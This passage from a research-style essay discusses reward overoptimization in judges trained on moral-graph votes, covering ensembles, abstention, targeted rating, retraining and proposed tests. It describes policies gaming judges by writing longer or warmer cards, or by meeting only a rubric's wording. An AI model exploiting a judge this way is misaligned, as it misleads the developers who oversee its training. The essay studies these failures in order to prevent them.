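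Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. A large β gives roughly the average score, and a very small β gives roughly the lowest. For the card that one judge overrates, β = 1 gives a score of 1.2.

Coste and colleagues trained five judges on the same data with different random seeds and chose the best of up to 12,500 answers. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, even when labels were flipped, but using the judges' average score did in that case. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01), which did not noticeably hurt performance.

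*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reduced the computing resources an ensemble needs by giving a single model three scoring layers, with results similar to those from three separate models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to training without a separate reward model, so a developer could use the rule when training a chatbot directly on pairs of answers labelled by the moral graph.

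Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles after testing them with human comparisons. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting model's 85.3% of the time with one judge, 87.3% with five judges that differed only in their final training, and 90% with five judges built on separately pretrained models. But reinforcement learning against this more varied ensemble doubled the length of summaries. On another task, about half of the chatbot's answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the training comparisons.

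More recent results also show a modest benefit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used up to five judges to choose the best of 32 answers to maths problems. Five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and overrated the chosen answers less. No other way of combining the scores was reliably better at picking correct answers than the plain average. However, the model writing the answers got only 3% of them right, so even good judges often had no correct answer to choose.

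### Why judges trained on the same votes share their errors

Afrin and Shihab use a formula for how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. For J judges whose errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7 judges with unrelated errors, and even a thousand would count as less than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges counted as about 1.5.

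Judges trained on one moral graph would probably have strongly correlated errors. If the longer card won in 90 of the 100 edges, every judge could learn to favour length. Different random seeds would make the judges disagree where the edges give little guidance, but these edges would push every judge towards length. Dividing the edges among the judges would not help either, because each share would contain the same pattern.

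Optimization makes this worse. If an AI writes a 400-word card, longer than any in the graph, all the judges may extend the pattern in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is why their ensembles failed. Ensembles can detect uncertainty in close cases, but they underestimate it far from the training data.

Comparing the judges with one another can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates a card by two points, the differences between their scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone are not enough to tell this case from one in which the card really is two points better, so the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble.

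She could at least make the judges less alike by building them on base models with different leanings, such as Llama and Gemma. If these judges disagreed about a pair, she would know that the result might depend on the base model. But the judges would still learn the same preference for length from the same edges.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features are far from those of the starting policy's answers, an approach that doesn't rely on disagreement. A similar penalty would probably lower the score of a 400-word card. It would also lower the score of a wiser value that was unlike anything people had written, and the purpose of letting an AI propose values is to find ones like that.

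*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers the reward where three simulated annotators disagree. Applied to values, this would favour the ones people disagree about least. A developer might want this effect for political reasons, but it would count against a wise value that only a minority had come to appreciate.

### Letting the judge abstain

A wiser-than judge could abstain on uncertain pairs instead of always picking a winner. To decide when to abstain, it could use a rule from *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* gives each score a range and counts a prediction as confident only if the two scores' ranges do not overlap.

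In the earlier example with four values, curiosity scored 2.08 and a healthy family environment 1.39, so the judge gave curiosity a 67% chance of being wiser. Suppose each score could be off by 0.5 in either direction. Curiosity's score could then be anywhere from 1.58 to 2.58, and a healthy family environment's from 0.89 to 1.89, so the chance that curiosity is wiser could be anywhere from 42% to 84%. Because the two score ranges overlap, the judge abstains.

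With the same margins, the judge would still score curiosity as wiser than keeping order, although nobody rated that pair either. Abstention removes low-confidence answers but not confident mistakes. If every model in an ensemble shares an error, the ensemble produces narrow ranges around the wrong scores.

*RewardUQ* reports that the quality of these ranges depends mostly on the model's size and starting point. It suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling. A judge of values built from such a model might inherit the biases of chatbot ratings, including a preference for long answers.

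The developer must also decide what the chatbot does when the judge abstains. Keeping the current value favours whichever value people rated first, while letting the chatbot choose reintroduces its base model's leanings. Abstaining because of uncertainty should be kept separate from answering "neither is wiser", which is a claim about the values themselves.

Accuracy alone can overstate how useful an abstaining judge is. A judge that answers 40 of 100 pairs and gets 36 right is 90% accurate on those 40, but it gives no help with the other 60.

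### Choosing which pair to put to people next

New votes can provide the outside evidence that an ensemble lacks. Suppose a developer has ten judges and can afford 15 votes on one more pair. The table shows three invented candidates:

| Unrated comparison | How the judges split | Conversations affected per day | Possible changes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or family environment, when motivation is an issue | 7 to 3 | 3,000 | 900 |
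| Curiosity or discipline, when a child needs daily medicine | 10 to 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Two values about describing weapons, when someone asks about a riot | 5 to 5 | 20 | 10 |

The last column multiplies the number of conversations by the share of judges in the minority. This gives a rough estimate of how many conversations would follow a different value after a vote. Taking influence into account, she should ask about curiosity and family environment, although she would choose the pair about weapons if she went only by uncertainty.

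She shows this pair to 15 people, who can also answer "neither". If 10 choose curiosity and five choose family environment, matching the judge's 67%, the scores stay the same. If 10 choose family environment instead, refitting the Bradley-Terry model raises its score from 1.39 to 1.85 and lowers curiosity's from 2.08 to 1.44, so the chatbot would follow a different value. The score for discipline would also fall, from 0.69 to 0.41, because it depends partly on the score for curiosity.

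This method would never select the comparison about medicine, because all ten judges agree on it. They wrongly favour curiosity there because curiosity won for homework. Targeted rating doesn't always work for ordinary reward models either. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by an ensemble's uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. *RewardUQ* cites more recent work suggesting that targeted rating can reduce the number of ratings developers need.

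A developer should therefore use some of her budget to collect votes on random pairs. If the judge gets 10 of 50 random pairs wrong, its error rate on all such pairs is probably between 9% and 31%. She could not estimate that rate from votes on pairs she chose for their difficulty.

### Retraining the judge on what won

Another remedy is to collect votes on the policy's highest-scoring outputs and retrain the judge on them. This directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar outputs. If voters reject the 400-word card, the judge can learn that extra length stops helping.

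Retraining can correct only the errors that voters notice. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that keep adapting to each other often end up with the same blind spots. For example, once long cards stop winning, the AI might write warmer cards that voters overrate as much as the judge does.

Developers also have little basis for predicting how much each round would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* leaves for future work the case where developers choose new comparisons based on earlier results.

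### Scoring against a card's criteria

A developer could check answers against a values card, as in one of the two 2024 designs, instead of asking for a single wisdom score. Such a check can be very specific. One criterion from Klingefjord and colleagues' trial is whether the chatbot can encourage someone to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda". A rater can point to the sentence in an answer that meets or breaks this criterion.

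Grading by rubric, a written set of criteria, makes errors easier to find because the developer can see which item earned a high score. In earlier research on personal preferences, reward models also became far more accurate when they received the person's own criteria. But a policy can learn to satisfy only the wording of each item. When a parent asks about homework, it might mention the child's interests several times without suggesting anything to try. Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the methods that policies can exploit.

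Criteria also don't determine which card should apply. To decide that, a developer could split the definition of "wiser" into separate questions, such as whether value A preserves what was important in value B, whether it explains how to balance B against other concerns, and whether someone who had learned A would still need B in this context. The invented card "Whole-Hearted Learning" would fail the second question because it doesn't specify when a parent should insist on homework. Nobody appears to have tested this design, and a language model answering the questions could still favour cards that merely sound balanced.

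### Testing on new contexts, values and raters

None of these remedies would show a developer whether the judge had learned about wisdom or found a shortcut. The following tests could help her find out, but they are all proposals, and nobody appears to have run any of them on a moral graph as of October 2026.

The usual test, holding back a random selection of rated pairs, is too easy. In the trial, each value appeared in an average of 2.4 pairs, so if a developer held back 20 pairs at random, many of their values would also appear in the training pairs. The judge could do well by memorizing that "Igniting Curiosity" is usually rated wiser. The developer should therefore hold out whole contexts, values and groups of raters.

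| What she holds out | Evidence of learning about wisdom | Evidence of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | The judge predicts when two values change places | It keeps the same order in every context |
| Values | It predicts votes on new cards better than simple rules do | It does no better than picking the longer card |
| Groups of raters | It predicts a new group's votes as well as other people's votes do | It does clearly worse than those votes |

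The comparison in the last row matters because groups may really disagree. If religious and non-religious voters choose different values, a judge trained on one group will fail on the other even if it used no shortcut. The first group's votes show how much agreement the developer can expect.

Besides length, she should compare the judge with its base model before training and with a rule that picks whichever value GPT-4 would present as the improvement. The test pairs should be a random sample of all pairs that could reasonably apply, not only those that GPT-4 rates as making a good story. She should also put similar contexts in the same set, either training or test, because contexts such as "When motivation is an issue" and "When a child ignores instructions" can describe the same scenario.

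The trial's graph is too small for this. Holding out 17 of its 85 values would remove about 36 of the 100 edges. With 20 test pairs, a judge that got 16 right might just have been luckier than a rule that got 14 right. The same success rates on 400 pairs, 320 right against 280, would be much stronger evidence.

This test treats the way people would vote as the correct answer, so a judge could pass it by predicting votes that the stories had distorted.

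### Reversing the stories

A developer could measure how much the stories sway voters by having a language model write two stories for each pair, one in each direction. The two stories should be equally long and vivid, and each participant should see only one of them.

Suppose 80% of voters call the move to curiosity a gain in wisdom, but only 20% say so about the move to discipline. This would suggest people were judging the values. If 80% approve of both moves, the original vote doesn't show that curiosity is wiser.

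The developer could then check the judge, which reads only the cards and the context. If it has learned about wisdom, it should be confident about pairs whose votes kept the same direction and much less confident about pairs whose votes flipped. If it is equally confident about both, it may instead have learned which changes GPT-4 can argue for.

This test comes closest to Taylor's standard, under which a real gain has no equally plausible story for the reverse change. It still relies on voters to recognize which stories are plausible, and a skilled writer might make even a bad change look good. Testing 100 pairs, with two stories each and 15 voters per story, would take 3,000 votes.

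### Matching cards for length and tone

To test for shortcuts in the cards, the developer could have a language model write short and long versions of each one, and plain and warm versions. The person who wrote the original value would check that each version still expresses it. The developer would then give the judge the same pair of values in different wordings.

If the judge agrees with people about which value is wiser 80% of the time when that value's card is longer and 78% of the time when it is shorter, it is probably responding to the value. If the figures are 95% and 35%, it depends heavily on length. She should vary length and tone separately, because a judge that can no longer use one may rely more on the other.

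The developer also needs new human votes on the rewritten cards. If people prefer a value more when its card is warmly worded, a judge that does the same is correct when measured against votes. To call this a shortcut, she would need a different standard, such as whether people would keep the value after living by it. Votes on cards of equal length and warmth would partly avoid this problem.

### Asking people who have lived by both values

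A developer could also ask people who have learned one value whether they still need the other. For the homework scenario, she might recruit 200 parents and ask them to live by curiosity for one month and discipline for another. Half of them, chosen at random, would start with curiosity. Afterwards, each parent would say which value they still needed when their child lacked motivation.

If the judge's scores predicted the parents' answers, that would be better evidence of wisdom than any number of votes on stories. If they predicted only the story votes, the judge would have learned what sounds wise to people who have not tried it. If most parents still needed both values, that would suggest that "neither" was the right answer.

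This test assumes that the correct answer is what people would say after living by both values. The random order would show whether parents favour the value they tried last, but it would not remove habits they had formed before the study. Nobody could ethically assign people a religious faith or an abortion. For those contexts, the developer could only interview people who had already changed from one value to the other, and should include people who had changed in each direction.

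### Optimizing against a judge with a known gold score

A developer could test the judge under optimization by repeating the gold-model experiment with values. A large language model would stand in for the raters and supply the gold scores for cards in many contexts. The developer would train judges on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of the model's edges, using several random seeds and more than one base model. An AI would then write cards for contexts the judges had never seen, and the developer would track the judge's score and the gold score as she picked the judge's top card from larger and larger sets.

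She could follow the method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which adds prompts to the training set in a fixed order, so each larger set includes the smaller ones. The paper also includes a version with noisy labels, about a third of which differ from what the gold scores imply. For values, she would add contexts instead of prompts. By the formula, the highest possible gain with 10,000 edges is only about a third larger than with 100, and she would need about 54,000 cards per context to reach it.

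She could also plant a shortcut, for example by choosing the training edges so that the longer card wins 90% of the time, while making sure that length has no effect on the gold score. If the gold score keeps rising with the judge's score and the winning cards do not grow longer, the judge has learned what the gold model rewards. If the judge's score rises while the gold score falls and the cards grow longer, it has learned the shortcut. Running the experiment with and without an ensemble, abstention or retraining would show how much each helps.

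The choice of gold model could affect the result. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less overoptimization with a model trained on the same comparisons as the judges than with a separate model. So the gold model should come from a different family and have no access to the judges' training edges. Even then, two reasonable gold models may give conflicting scores. Afrin and Shihab compared two models as standards of quality and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

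In this test, the gold model's output is the correct answer by definition. A good result would show that a judge can recover a consistent standard from that many edges and still match it when used to pick winners from many draws, but not that the standard is wise or that people's votes are as consistent as a model's. The developer could partly check this by showing people the winning cards from 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws without saying which is which. If people's approval peaks at far fewer draws than the gold score does, she should set her limit by their votes.
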